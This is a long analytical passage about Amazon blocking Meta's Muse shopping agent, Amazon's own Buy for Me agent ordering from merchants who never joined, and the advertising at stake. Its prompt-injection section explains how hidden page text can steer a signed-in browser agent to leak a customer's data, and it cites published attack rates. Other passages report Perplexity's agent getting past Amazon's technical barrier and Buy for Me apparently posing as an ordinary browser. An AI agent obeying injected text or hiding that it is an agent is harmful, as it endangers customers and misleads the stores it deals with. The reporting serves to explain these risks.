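Amazon also wants agents to identify themselves. James (2026) reports in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* that Amazon complained it had no advance notice of Muse's access to its store. But Amazon has not offered to admit every agent that identifies itself, and it could still block one that does. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would have to provide a "fair exchange of value", according to Herrera.

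In practice, Home Depot's policy may be closer to Walmart's than Brown's statement suggests. Meta is large enough to negotiate over how Muse identifies itself. If every other maker has to do the same, Home Depot will be approving agents one at a time, much as Walmart does. Small developers would benefit from the simpler condition only if Home Depot published a way for any agent to identify itself without asking first.

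## Amazon's case for blocking outside agents

Amazon's rule requiring outside agents to identify themselves was in force by May 30, 2025, more than a year before Brown described Home Depot's. Amazon can still refuse an agent that follows the rule.

### Amazon's terms for agents

The rule is in the "Agents" section of Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the contract that customers accept by using the site. The section defines an agent as a program or service that acts for a person or organization with full or partial autonomy. This definition clearly covers Muse and, read literally, might also cover a browser extension that tries coupon codes at checkout.

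The section applies to anyone who uses, allows or enables an agent, so it covers the customer who sends Muse to Amazon as well as the company that built it. An agent must:

- put its name in the line of text that a browser sends with each page request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]";
- avoid imitating the speed or pattern of a person's typing and clicking, and leave CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from software) unsolved;
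- answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is a person or a computer;
- respect any measure that Amazon uses to block or limit agents.

Amazon may limit any agent at its "sole discretion", and an agent must leave if Amazon asks it to. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, confirms that the clause was in force on August 11, 2026, and labels it unique among the 352 platforms the service tracks. Amazon revised other parts of the contract three days later but not this section, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The rules were more than 15 months old when Meta launched Muse, so Amazon can't have written them with Muse in mind.

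Any program can send the text "Agent/Muse", as the earlier forgery showed. PPC Land argues that the bans on imitating people and solving CAPTCHAs matter so much because Amazon asks agents for a name without requiring a signature to prove it.

Another part of the contract is harder for a shopping agent to obey. Amazon licenses its site for personal, non-commercial use, and the license excludes any collection and use of product listings, descriptions or prices. An agent has to collect Amazon's price to do something as basic as comparing detergent at Amazon and Walmart, so it could break the contract even if it identified itself in every request. Read literally, the terms also cover a person who writes down prices by hand to compare them, but Amazon has little reason to pursue someone for that.

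Amazon has been more accommodating to sellers' software. Under a policy that took effect in March 2026, sellers' agents must identify themselves, follow Amazon's rules and stop if asked. Amazon also told sellers it might restrict these agents "in certain instances". The agents adjust prices and run advertising campaigns, which helps Amazon's marketplace. The formal rules are much the same as those for shoppers' agents, so the different treatment comes from how Amazon uses its discretion.

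### Which agents Amazon has blocked, and how

Amazon has used several methods against agents from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, and some are much weaker than others. News reports often say that Amazon blocks these agents, as though it had done the same thing to each.

The weakest barrier is robots.txt, a public file in which a website's owner asks named programs to stay out of some or all of its pages. The file can't enforce the request. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to the file. They included ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and the French AI company Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the change, thought Amazon was trying to keep its data out of AI training and was probably too late.

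Amazon's later additions had more to do with shopping. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that they covered OAI-SearchBot, which supports OpenAI's search engine, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer a user's question. EMARKETER notes that the file isn't legally binding and the bots can ignore it. It also works only against programs that give their real names, as ChatGPT-User can. Software posing as an ordinary browser would never check the file for instructions.

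| Company | Target | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | Requests to stop, a technical barrier, a legal letter and a lawsuit | Late 2024 to November 2025 |
| Meta, Google | Crawlers | robots.txt | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User, OAI-SearchBot | robots.txt | November 2025 |
| Meta | Muse | Terms of use, with a technical block and a notice to users | September 2026 |

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store in late 2024, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon said in its lawsuit that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within a day that got around it.

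There is less evidence on how Amazon treats Google's and OpenAI's agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon is working to block them, and The Straits Times says it has moved to restrict them. Neither describes a notice like the one Muse users saw. The safest conclusion is that Amazon has blocked Muse, tried to block Comet, and restricted Google's and OpenAI's software at least through robots.txt.

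### The Muse block in September 2026

Amazon told the technology news site GeekWire that Meta launched Muse on September 8 without notifying it that the agent would use Amazon's store. Amazon then asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, but Meta declined. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to denied requests in the plural, so Amazon seems to have asked more than once.

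On Sunday, September 20, twelve days after the launch, Amazon began showing a pop-up to Muse users who tried to shop there. The message was that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and that customers had agreed to those conditions, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). This wording made customers partly responsible for the breach. Amazon can close accounts for breaking its terms, though it doesn't appear to have threatened to close individual Muse users' accounts.

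Amazon blocked Meta's Muse AI assistant over concerns about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's GeekWire article *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' sign-in details.

Amazon hasn't explained how it recognized an agent that didn't identify itself. Muse may be easier to recognize than Comet because many customers' Muse requests probably come from the same ranges of network addresses in Meta's cloud, whereas Comet's come from customers' home connections.

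Meta's main answer to the security complaint, that Muse's AI is never shown the stored password, was already public. TechSpot finds that this partly contradicts Amazon's account, but both could be true, since Meta's system can capture a password without showing it to the language model. Meta's design protects the customer if the model makes a mistake or is hijacked, but Amazon objects to Meta having the password at all.

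### Passwords and order history

Someone who gives Muse an Amazon password gives it access to the whole account, because a password can't be restricted to certain purchases, such as household goods under $20. The account may hold saved cards, the home addresses of friends who have received gifts, and a record of every purchase for 20 years. Amazon uses the same account for Alexa, Prime Video and its music service.

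The risk also grows with the number of people who use Muse, because a serious breach at Meta could expose all the Amazon passwords it holds at once. Meta could be holding passwords for a very large number of Amazon accounts, although neither company has said how many. After a breach, Amazon would have to deal with the fraudulent orders and angry customers even though its own systems had worked properly.

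Amazon could press a related argument about stolen accounts harder than it has. Stores detect these accounts partly by noticing odd sign-ins, such as a new device in a data center ordering at 3 a.m. A legitimate Muse order could look much the same. If Amazon had to let such orders through, it would either catch fewer thieves or interrupt many honest customers to check who they were.

Order history is also sensitive because purchases can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a religion. A signed-in browser agent can read the whole list even if the customer asked it only to reorder shampoo. The News International mentions reports that Muse could see the contents of users' messages without the necessary permission. Those reports don't concern Amazon accounts, but they make it harder to rely on Meta's assurances about what Muse can access.

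Since July 2026, before Muse existed, Amazon's order confirmation emails have left out product names and pictures. The News International attributes this to a fear that competing AI systems would harvest the information. With those details, an agent that can read a customer's email could rebuild much of their Amazon history without visiting Amazon. The change protects customers who gave an app access to their inbox without thinking about receipts. It also makes the emails less useful to everyone else and stops customers from sharing their own receipts with an assistant they have chosen. Either concern for privacy or a wish to keep purchase data from rivals would explain the change.

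### Agents that don't say what they are

Amazon's simplest argument is about openness. In its statement on Comet, Amazon said that applications offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Amazon compared these applications to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. Ten months later, an Amazon spokesperson gave GeekWire nearly the same sentence about Muse.

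The delivery comparison has some merit. Some delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking, and restaurants complained about wrong menus, cold food and customers who blamed them. California responded with a law, in force since 2021, that requires apps to get the restaurant's agreement. An online store could have similar complaints about an agent that gets orders wrong under the store's name.

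But a delivery app sells its own service to the public and sends its own couriers, whereas Muse signs in as a particular customer and buys what that customer could have bought directly. Meta could reasonably compare this to asking a friend to do some shopping, which doesn't normally require the shop's consent. That comparison is imperfect, because a friend doesn't work for an advertising company or shop for millions of other people at the same time. Amazon will also have to meet its own standard when Buy for Me orders from other retailers.

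Amazon seems to require agents to identify themselves without treating them better when they do, which suggests that hiding is not its main objection. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025, and Google added Google-Agent to its public list of crawlers in March 2026, PPC Land reports. Amazon has still moved to restrict both companies' agents. It also asked Meta to withdraw Muse from Amazon, while Home Depot was discussing how Muse could identify itself. Amazon may have thought removal was the quickest way to protect customers while it and Meta worked out the details.

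### Prices, delivery dates and search results

Amazon also argues that outside agents serve shoppers badly. In its statement on Comet, it complained of a "significantly degraded" shopping and customer service experience. Jassy said in autumn 2025 that many existing agents gave inaccurate information about prices, delivery and stock, according to Modern Retail (2025). He added that Amazon and the agents' makers had to find a way to give customers a good experience.

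This complaint is plausible because the price and delivery date of an Amazon product can vary. Several sellers may offer the same bottle of detergent, a coupon may need an extra click, and the delivery date depends on the customer's address and whether they pay for Prime, Amazon's membership program. An assistant using a week-old copy of the page could easily quote $14 to a customer who would pay $17 and wait until Thursday.

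This complaint applies much less to Muse, because a signed-in browser agent reads the live page with the customer's own address and membership and sees the same price and delivery date the customer would. Muse could still miss a coupon or choose the wrong seller, as a hurried shopper could. The complaint fits chatbots that rely on copied or indirect data much better, but Amazon has made it harder for them to get live data by telling OpenAI's live page-fetcher not to access its site.

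The News International describes a test in which Muse successfully bought tank tops from Amazon while other products were in the basket. This is slightly harder than it sounds, because a clumsy agent might have bought everything in the basket. But one success is very little evidence of how often Muse makes mistakes. Amazon is well placed to find out by comparing returns and complaints for orders it believes agents placed with those for ordinary orders. It doesn't appear to have published such figures. Until it does, the quality argument is only a reasonable suspicion, and Amazon also wants customers to use its own assistant.

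### Prompt injection

The best technical support for Amazon's position comes from research on other companies' browser agents. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't always distinguish the two. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions on a page, and the agent, signed in as the customer, follows them as if the customer had written them.

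A large online store is risky for such an agent because sellers write the product descriptions and strangers write the reviews. An agent that reads carefully before buying will take in a lot of text that neither its user nor Amazon wrote. A dishonest seller might use that text to steer the agent to a bad product, and a more ambitious attacker might use it to get the customer's address or order history.

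The weakness is well documented. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that text hidden on a page could lead Comet to collect private information from another service where the user was signed in and send it to an attacker. Brave had a commercial interest in finding the flaw, but it demonstrated the attack as well as describing it.

Anthropic published figures for its own browser agent the same month. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added new safeguards and 11.2% afterward. By November 2025, with a newer model and better defenses, the rate was about 1% in a different test, but Anthropic still described the remaining risk as meaningful. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

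Even if only 1% of attacks succeed, a store might worry because agents shop at a large scale, though almost no individual customer will ever see a failure. Suppose Muse's users sent it on 10 million shopping trips a week, and one trip in 10,000 ran into hostile text. Muse would face 1,000 attacks a week, and about ten would succeed. The number of trips and the share with hostile text are invented, and Anthropic's tests measured deliberate attacks on a different agent. Comparable figures for Muse don't appear to be public.

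Meta's own defenses, Sentinel and the customer's approval, should stop many fraudulent purchases, provided the customer reads the request. They may do less against a leak, because reading an order history is normal for a shopping agent and the customer may never be asked about it. The payment protections have the same gap, since a single-use card number doesn't help once a customer's address has leaked.

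Amazon doesn't appear to have identified any Muse customer who lost money or data this way. That is weak evidence of safety, since Muse had been out for less than two weeks when Amazon blocked it. Amazon's own assistant reads the same sellers' descriptions and reviews, so it faces a similar problem. But Amazon can test its own assistant, limit what it can access and fix it when something goes wrong, none of which it can do with Muse.

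### What a separate interface would fix

Most of these risks come from letting software use a customer's full account through pages designed for people. An interface with limits, similar to Walmart's Agent Gateway, would change that. The table is based on an OAuth sign-in, where the agent holds a token instead of the password.

| Risk | What the interface would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
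| Stored passwords | The agent's maker no longer needs the password | Someone could steal the token, though it would allow fewer actions |
| Order history | The store can choose not to offer it | The agent's maker can keep a record of orders the agent places |
| Hidden agents | The store knows which company's agent is calling | Other agents can still pose as people on the ordinary site |
| Prompt injection | The agent sees fewer pages and has fewer powers | Reviews and descriptions can still carry hostile text |
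| Wrong prices or dates | The store sends current data for that customer | The agent can still choose badly |

The gains are largest for passwords and order history, Amazon's most serious complaints. A thief who stole a token from Meta's systems might be able to search for products and place orders up to a limit. Amazon could then cancel, within minutes, every token issued to Muse, and customers wouldn't have to change their passwords. Under the current method, Amazon would first have to work out which customers had given Muse a password.

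Prompt injection is the hardest risk to remove. A store could send agents only prices, sizes and ratings, but an agent that can't read reviews is much worse at choosing. Muse also reads email and other websites, so hostile text from elsewhere could influence what it does at Amazon. Spending limits and user approval would limit the damage from a bad order but wouldn't prevent the attack. An interface also wouldn't stop people from connecting a badly made agent and approving whatever it suggests.

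Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and has built interfaces for outside software for decades, so it could presumably build one for shopping agents. It would have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, support the companies that connect, and monitor for abuse. Those are fair reasons to go slowly, but they don't explain why Amazon offered Meta no access at all, when Walmart had a trial version running a month after the block.

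### Jassy's "fair exchange of value"

Amazon's public position softened in November 2026. Jassy told a Semafor conference on November 17 that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to give customers a good experience, much as he had said a year earlier, and provide a "fair exchange of value". Weeks before the conference, he had told investors that few customers were buying through such agents.

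Amazon already earns money when an outside agent brings it an order, so Jassy's condition suggests that an order alone isn't enough. Amazon might also want a payment from the agent's maker, space for sponsored products in the agent's answers, or information about what the shopper was looking for and why. Jassy doesn't appear to have said which.

Eight days later, Herrera reported that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store. People familiar with the talks said the two major issues were search results and advertising. Amazon worried about losing revenue from its $68.6 billion advertising business and about the quality of the products Muse would show. Its executives also feared that agents would weaken Amazon's relationship with its customers. The companies still had to settle how Muse would connect, and Amazon's plans for its own AI shopping tools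 further complicated the talks.

Paid placements would make search results difficult to handle. Suppose a Muse user asks for detergent and Amazon returns 20 products, with two paid placements at the top. If Muse can ignore the order and pick the cheapest, the brands get very little for their money. If Meta has to keep the paid products at the top, Amazon's advertisers influence what Muse recommends. Labels would help, but someone would still have to decide whether an agent working for the customer should give those two products any extra weight. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it may want a say in who sells those positions.

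Herrera wrote that any deal would probably need approval from both chief executives, and that it was unclear whether or when the companies would reach one. Both companies declined to comment. Neither appears to have announced an agreement by early December, so Muse users still could not use it to shop on Amazon during the busiest shopping week of the year.

In September, Amazon publicly complained about passwords, privacy and hidden software. Two months later, the people describing the talks stressed advertising, search results and customer relationships. This makes the security reasons look less important, because Amazon would have no reason to discuss advertising if it believed Muse was too dangerous to admit on any terms.

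This evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed people, who may have passed on only the most newsworthy parts of the talks. Security may have been part of the discussion about how Muse would connect, or the engineers may have found it easy to settle. A company can also sincerely object to stored passwords and still want to be paid for access. Most likely, security is a good reason for Amazon to refuse the version of Muse that Meta launched, while money and control explain why Amazon hasn't offered Muse a safer way to connect.

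The terms of any agreement should be better evidence of Amazon's motives than either company's statements. If Muse returns to Amazon through a limited interface and Meta deletes its stored Amazon passwords, Amazon will have fixed the problem it complained about in September. But if Muse returns with the same stored passwords and Amazon gets a share of the advertising money, it will be hard to believe that the passwords were the main objection.

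## Amazon's own agent on other retailers' sites

While Amazon kept Muse out of its store, its own agent, Buy for Me, continued to order from other companies' websites. Buy for Me depends on Shop Direct, a program that puts products Amazon doesn't sell into Amazon's search results.

### How an order works

Amazon's software originally built Shop Direct listings by collecting product and price information from stores' public web pages, GeekWire reported. Since March 2026 merchants have also been able to send Amazon a product feed, a file of items, prices and stock levels that updates automatically. In November Amazon added a free portal. A merchant opens an account, confirms its website and shares its catalog, according to Schock's *Amazon Shop Direct* (2026).

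Suppose a shopper searches Amazon's app for a notebook from a small stationery brand that doesn't sell there. Amazon describes the steps roughly like this:

1. Amazon shows the notebook with the label "Shop Direct" and the name of the brand's store. One button takes the shopper to that store's website. Some products also have a Buy for Me button.
2. If the shopper taps Buy for Me, an Amazon checkout page opens with the delivery address, tax, shipping fee and payment method. The shopper confirms the order there.
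3. Amazon's agent goes to the brand's website and completes the checkout with the shopper's name, address and payment details. At launch the agent used Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude.
4. The brand emails a confirmation, which Amazon passes on. The shopper can also track the order in Amazon's app.
5. The brand ships the notebook and handles any return, exchange or question.

The brand is therefore the seller. A shopper with a faulty notebook has to return it to the brand, whose website they may never have visited.

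The brand gets the shopper's real name and address but not their real email address. Amazon creates a new email address for each order and forwards messages in both directions, according to its merchant FAQ, as quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores*. Amazon adds in the FAQ that the relay may reduce duplicate promotional emails. A store that identifies customers by email address could count a shopper who buys three times as three new customers.

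Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether the brand receives the shopper's ordinary card number or a substitute. It describes the payment details as encrypted, but the brand's payment company must be able to read a number to charge it.

### Growth since 2025

Shop Direct began in February 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). Amazon started testing Buy for Me in April with some US users of its app.

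| Date | Products in Shop Direct | Products available through Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No figure | A limited number |
| November 2025 | No figure | More than 500,000, up from 65,000 |
| March 2026 | More than 100 million, from over 400,000 merchants | Tens of millions |
| November 2026 | Hundreds of millions | No new figure |

In March 2026, Amazon's agent, Buy for Me, could buy a minority of the products Amazon listed from other stores, while most had only a link. Reports sometimes confuse the two groups. Buy for Me grew at least 40-fold in about four months.

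These figures are for products on offer, not sales. Amazon told Modern Retail it couldn't track whether people bought anything after following a Shop Direct link. Amazon places the Buy for Me orders itself, so it must know how many there have been, but it doesn't appear to have published the number.

### Which stores it buys from

There is little sign that Amazon's agent shops on the sites of large retailers such as Walmart. Amazon described the stores at launch as brand stores, and the named merchants who have complained all run small businesses. The March figures work out to an average of about 250 products per merchant, far fewer than a large general retailer sells, although a few merchants could have huge catalogs.

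Amazon says large and small brands have asked to join Buy for Me, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of the merchants. The agent probably buys mainly from brands' own online shops, many of them small. This matters for the comparison with Muse because a stationery shop has much less power than Amazon to keep an agent out.

### Alexa for Shopping

Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 by combining Rufus, its earlier shopping assistant, with the Alexa+ voice assistant. Customers can ask it to compare products, track prices, fill a cart or buy a product when its price falls to a set level. It can also suggest products from Shop Direct, and if a product is eligible, Buy for Me places the order.

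More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to October 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Interactions rose 570% in a year, and Jassy said US customers who used it spent 50% more per order than those who didn't. Amazon had earlier said that Rufus helped more than 300 million customers in 2025.

The number of users is less impressive than it looks, because Amazon put the assistant inside its main search bar, where someone who typed one question might count as a user. The spending figure doesn't show that the assistant made people spend more. A person choosing a laptop has more reason to ask for advice than someone reordering batteries, and would have spent more anyway. None of these figures shows how many people used Buy for Me.

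Amazon was still expanding the assistant in November 2026. It brought some of these shopping features to Canada, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026) reported that Amazon also let invited US customers build a cart by text message. Shop Direct remained limited to the United States.

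### Merchants who never signed up

Angie Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and had avoided selling on Amazon ever since. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon", some of them for products that were out of stock or that she no longer sold. She then found her catalog on Amazon. The listing for one vinyl sticker showed a photo of pants, which she has never sold.

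Chua told Modern Retail (*Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products*, 2026) that Amazon had turned her business into a drop shipper "against our will". A drop shipper ships goods that another company has sold under its own name. Chua was technically still the seller, but several merchants feared that customers would think they had chosen to sell on Amazon.

Her Instagram video about it led other owners to search for their own brands. Amanda Stewart found about 4,000 products from Mochi Kids, her children's clothing company in Salt Lake City. She had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had filled some before realizing where they came from. One of her suppliers forbids sales on Amazon, so Stewart had to convince it that she hadn't broken their agreement.

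Emi Moon, who runs the digital art brand Peachie Kei, found her whole catalog on Amazon, including gift cards. Chelsea Ward of the stationery brand Sketchy Notions found hers there too.

The most worrying case may involve Sammy Gorin, a New York artist who sells paper goods. She keeps wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where shops must prove that they qualify for tax-free orders. Gorin told Modern Retail that she was able to buy a wholesale product through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe tax on their orders, and they would see prices she hides from them. Amazon says it uses public information, and it isn't clear how the product became available there.

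Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business, told Bloomberg Law that the strange orders hadn't worried her at first because "we were getting customers" (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026). Then people began to complain that Amazon's listings didn't always match her products.

Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes a post by a merchant who made a more serious accusation, that Amazon had listed products above the store's price. The merchant feared chargebacks, in which a bank takes a payment back from the store after the cardholder disputes it. Amazon says the store charges the card, so Amazon wouldn't obviously gain from listing a higher price. An out-of-date price seems at least as likely as a deliberate markup.

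### Amazon's reply and the opt-out

Amazon told Modern Retail that it was still testing both programs, that it had received positive feedback and that the programs helped businesses reach new customers. It also said it checks a product's stock and price on the merchant's website and doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products. The checks evidently missed some of Chua's discontinued products, and Amazon's denial about images doesn't explain the pants.

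A merchant can opt out by emailing branddirect@amazon.com, and Amazon says it removes products promptly. Chua emailed and Amazon took down her listings, but she said incomplete ones remained, with jumbled titles and keywords from her shop. EcommerceBytes reported that, as of January 2026, opting out applied to both programs, so a merchant couldn't keep the free links while refusing purchases by Amazon's agent.

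The opt-out also works only for merchants who know they are in the programs. Amazon announced the 400,000-merchant figure on the same day that it announced product feeds, so it had probably listed most of those merchants using information it had collected itself. Chua's survey had drawn 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. Those responses don't show how many of the 400,000 merchants objected, because merchants who hadn't noticed their listings had no reason to answer.

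### Amazon's rules for agents, applied to Buy for Me

Botcrawl's *Amazon Buy For Me*, an entry in a directory of bots, gives "Agent/AmazonBuyForMe" as an example of the identifier Amazon's agent sends, which is the form Amazon requires of outside agents. But cside's *How to Block Amazon Buy for Me on Your Website* (2026) reports that the agent looks like a standard browser when it makes a purchase. If so, Buy for Me breaks Amazon's own rule when a store most needs to know that it is dealing with an agent. cside sells tools for detecting such agents, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

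Centinel Analytica, another company that screens bots, has found nothing published by Amazon that would let it confirm that a visitor using the Buy for Me name is really Amazon's agent. Merchants can recognize the agent's orders by their buyforme.amazon addresses, but only after it has gone through checkout. Amazon says Muse provided less identification than this.

Sources disagree on whether Buy for Me respects a site's blocks, as outside agents must on Amazon. Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?* says the agent is not expected to follow robots.txt, while Botcrawl lists it as doing so. Amazon says its product-discovery crawler processes the file, but it isn't clear whether that crawler supplies Shop Direct. Merchants who want to refuse in advance therefore can't be sure what to write in the file.

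Shopify, whose software runs many small online stores, added a rule to its merchants' robots.txt files requiring "buy-for-me" agents to include human review, Digiday reports. Amazon's Buy for Me arguably complies because the shopper confirms the order, though on Amazon's page rather than the store's.

Amazon does much better on leaving when asked. It removed Chua's products, if untidily, whereas Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

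Amazon's strongest point is its objection to Muse's stored passwords. It can object without contradicting itself because Buy for Me appears to check out as a guest. Amazon lists only a name, an address and payment details as the information Buy for Me passes on, and says it can't see a customer's other orders from the brand. Guest checkout is safer, but the shopper may lose a little, since a guest order probably won't earn loyalty points or get a member's discount.

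Amazon's position on accuracy is hard to defend, because merchants found the same kinds of mistakes in its listings that Jassy had criticized in outside agents. Product feeds should have made these mistakes rarer since March, at least for merchants who use the feeds, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published an error rate.

Amazon's treatment of product listings is also one-sided. Its conditions of use forbid visitors to collect its listings and prices, yet it collected other stores' listings and turned them into product pages in its own app. Muse intrudes less than this because it reads Amazon's pages on behalf of a particular customer. According to *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026), merchants who join Shop Direct give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free license to use their catalog data and create new works from it.

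### Amazon's best answer

Amazon could say that merchants benefit from Buy for Me without giving anything up. A brand gets an order it might otherwise have missed, pays Amazon no fee, keeps control of its prices and can leave at any time, and nobody has to share a password.

This is a good answer on security, but it doesn't address consent. Amazon said at launch that "brands have the choice if they want to participate", and later told Perplexity to respect businesses' decisions about whether to take part. But Amazon treated merchants who had never heard of its program as if they had agreed to join. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted Amazon's robots.txt changes, told Modern Retail that the approach was "very unlike Amazon", which normally requires brands to apply, be invited or set up their own listings.

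Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps fits Buy for Me better than Muse. Like the apps that listed restaurants without asking them, Amazon took orders for Chua's products and left her to cancel the ones she couldn't fill. If the apps needed the restaurants' agreement, it is hard to see why Amazon didn't need hers.

Amazon can also arrange access by agreement. Three days after it began blocking Muse, it let sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude, according to *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon could remove most of the inconsistency by listing only merchants who have signed up through a feed or the portal, but it doesn't appear to have promised to do so.

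### Why Amazon lists what it doesn't stock

Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president of core shopping, told Modern Retail in March 2026 that she wanted Amazon to be "a trusted first place" for people to start shopping. She declined to share plans for making money from Shop Direct. The program can still be worth running for free, because a shopper who can't find a brand on Amazon may go to Google and do the rest of their shopping from there. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* argues that Amazon had been losing ground to Google as a place to search for products.

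Outside listings also make Amazon's assistant more useful. An assistant limited to Amazon's own listings can't point a shopper to a better notebook sold elsewhere. Doerr said she wanted her shopping agent to know about "all of the inventory that exists in the world". Kaziukėnas was more skeptical. He thought the feeds mainly improved Amazon's data, and that the benefit to merchants was unclear.

Amazon may also learn which brands its customers want that it doesn't sell. Its merchant FAQ prohibits it from using Buy for Me transactions to decide what to stock or charge in its own store. As EcommerceBytes quotes it, the rule doesn't mention what people search for and tap in Amazon's app before they buy. Those searches and taps could reveal much of the same demand.

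Buy for Me also helps Amazon compete with Muse. PYMNTS's *The New Storefront Is the AI Conversation* argues that if people let Alexa watch prices and reorder goods, Amazon captures their intention to buy before they start a cart. That works less well if customers need a second assistant for everything Amazon doesn't sell. Jassy told investors in October that he expected to work with general-purpose agents, but that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent people used to shop at Amazon.

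An agent like Muse has the advantage of being able to shop at many stores. Buy for Me lets Amazon's assistant buy from some other stores too, while Amazon's block stops Muse from offering Amazon's products. While both remain in place, a customer who wants one assistant for Amazon and small brands' websites has a good reason to choose Amazon's.

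## How much advertising income and customer data each retailer stands to lose

The most common explanation for why Amazon keeps agents out while Walmart let Muse in is that Amazon has more advertising income to protect. Brands and sellers paid Amazon $68.6 billion for advertising in 2025, more than ten times what Walmart took in, and an agent that compares products for a customer may ignore sponsored listings. This explains Amazon's decision fairly well but Walmart's less well, because Walmart also relies heavily on advertising for its profit growth.

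### Advertising, sales and profit

| Retailer | Total revenue | Advertising income | Advertising per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | About $717 billion | $68.6 billion | $9.57 |
| Walmart (year to January 2026) | $713.2 billion | Nearly $6.4 billion | $0.90 |
| Home Depot (year to February 2026) | About $165 billion | Well under $9 billion | Unclear |

Walmart's revenue figure comes from its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), and its advertising income figure comes from *A message from John Furner* (Furner, 2026). The last column is only a rough comparison of size, because Walmart records some advertising income as a reduction in its costs and the rest as sales.

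Home Depot sells advertising to its suppliers through Orange Apron Media. *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026) cites eMarketer projections that give Amazon and Walmart 88% of the $74.4 billion US retail media market. The remaining amount, about $8.9 billion, is the ceiling in the table. Home Depot shares it with Target, Kroger, Instacart and many others, so advertising probably has little influence on its policy toward agents.

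Amazon's advertising brought in $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier (Xinhua, 2026, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*). That was $172 million less than in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*). The two quarters together came to about $39.5 billion, a pace of $79 billion a year even without the holiday season.

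The 11% was Amazon's slowest advertising growth in nearly four years. Part of the slowdown probably came from the timing of Prime Day, its big annual sale, which Amazon held in the second quarter of 2026 instead of the third. Amazon (2026) estimates that the change took about four percentage points off the growth of its total sales. Agents probably contributed little, because Muse could shop at Amazon for only 12 days of the quarter. Jassy says outside agents have had no meaningful effect on Amazon's advertising, which is believable, though Amazon's own block is part of the reason.

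Amazon doesn't appear to report its advertising profit, but its results allow a rough check. Its North America and International segments, which include its stores and most of its advertising, made $10.3 billion in operating income in the third quarter. If Amazon keeps more than about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, the rest of those two segments lost money that quarter. That is plausible, because showing a sponsored listing costs far less than delivering a parcel.

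Walmart says more about its profit, but it usually groups advertising with other businesses. Advertising and memberships made up nearly a third of its operating income in the quarter to January 2026, according to Zacks' *Walmart's Ad Business Jumps 37%*. In August, chief financial officer John David Rainey said that advertising, memberships and the marketplace together produced 45% of the growth in quarterly operating income, Sunil reports.

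Walmart's operating income rose by $480 million in the year to January 2026, from $29.34 billion to $29.82 billion, according to Retail Insight Network. Its advertising income rose by about $2 billion in the same year. Some of that increase came from Vizio, a television maker with its own costs that Walmart bought in December 2024. Even so, Walmart's operating income would probably have fallen if its advertising hadn't grown.

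### If a tenth of orders came through agents

A simple example shows how much money is at risk. It assumes that:

- a tenth of each retailer's online orders, by value, move to outside agents;
- the same customers would otherwise have placed those orders themselves;
- agents ignore every advertisement, so advertising income falls by a tenth.

Amazon would lose about $6.9 billion a year and Walmart about $640 million.

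To find the payment that would make each company whole, divide the lost advertising by the value of the orders the agents place. If A is yearly advertising income and V is the yearly value of online orders, the payment on a $100 order is:

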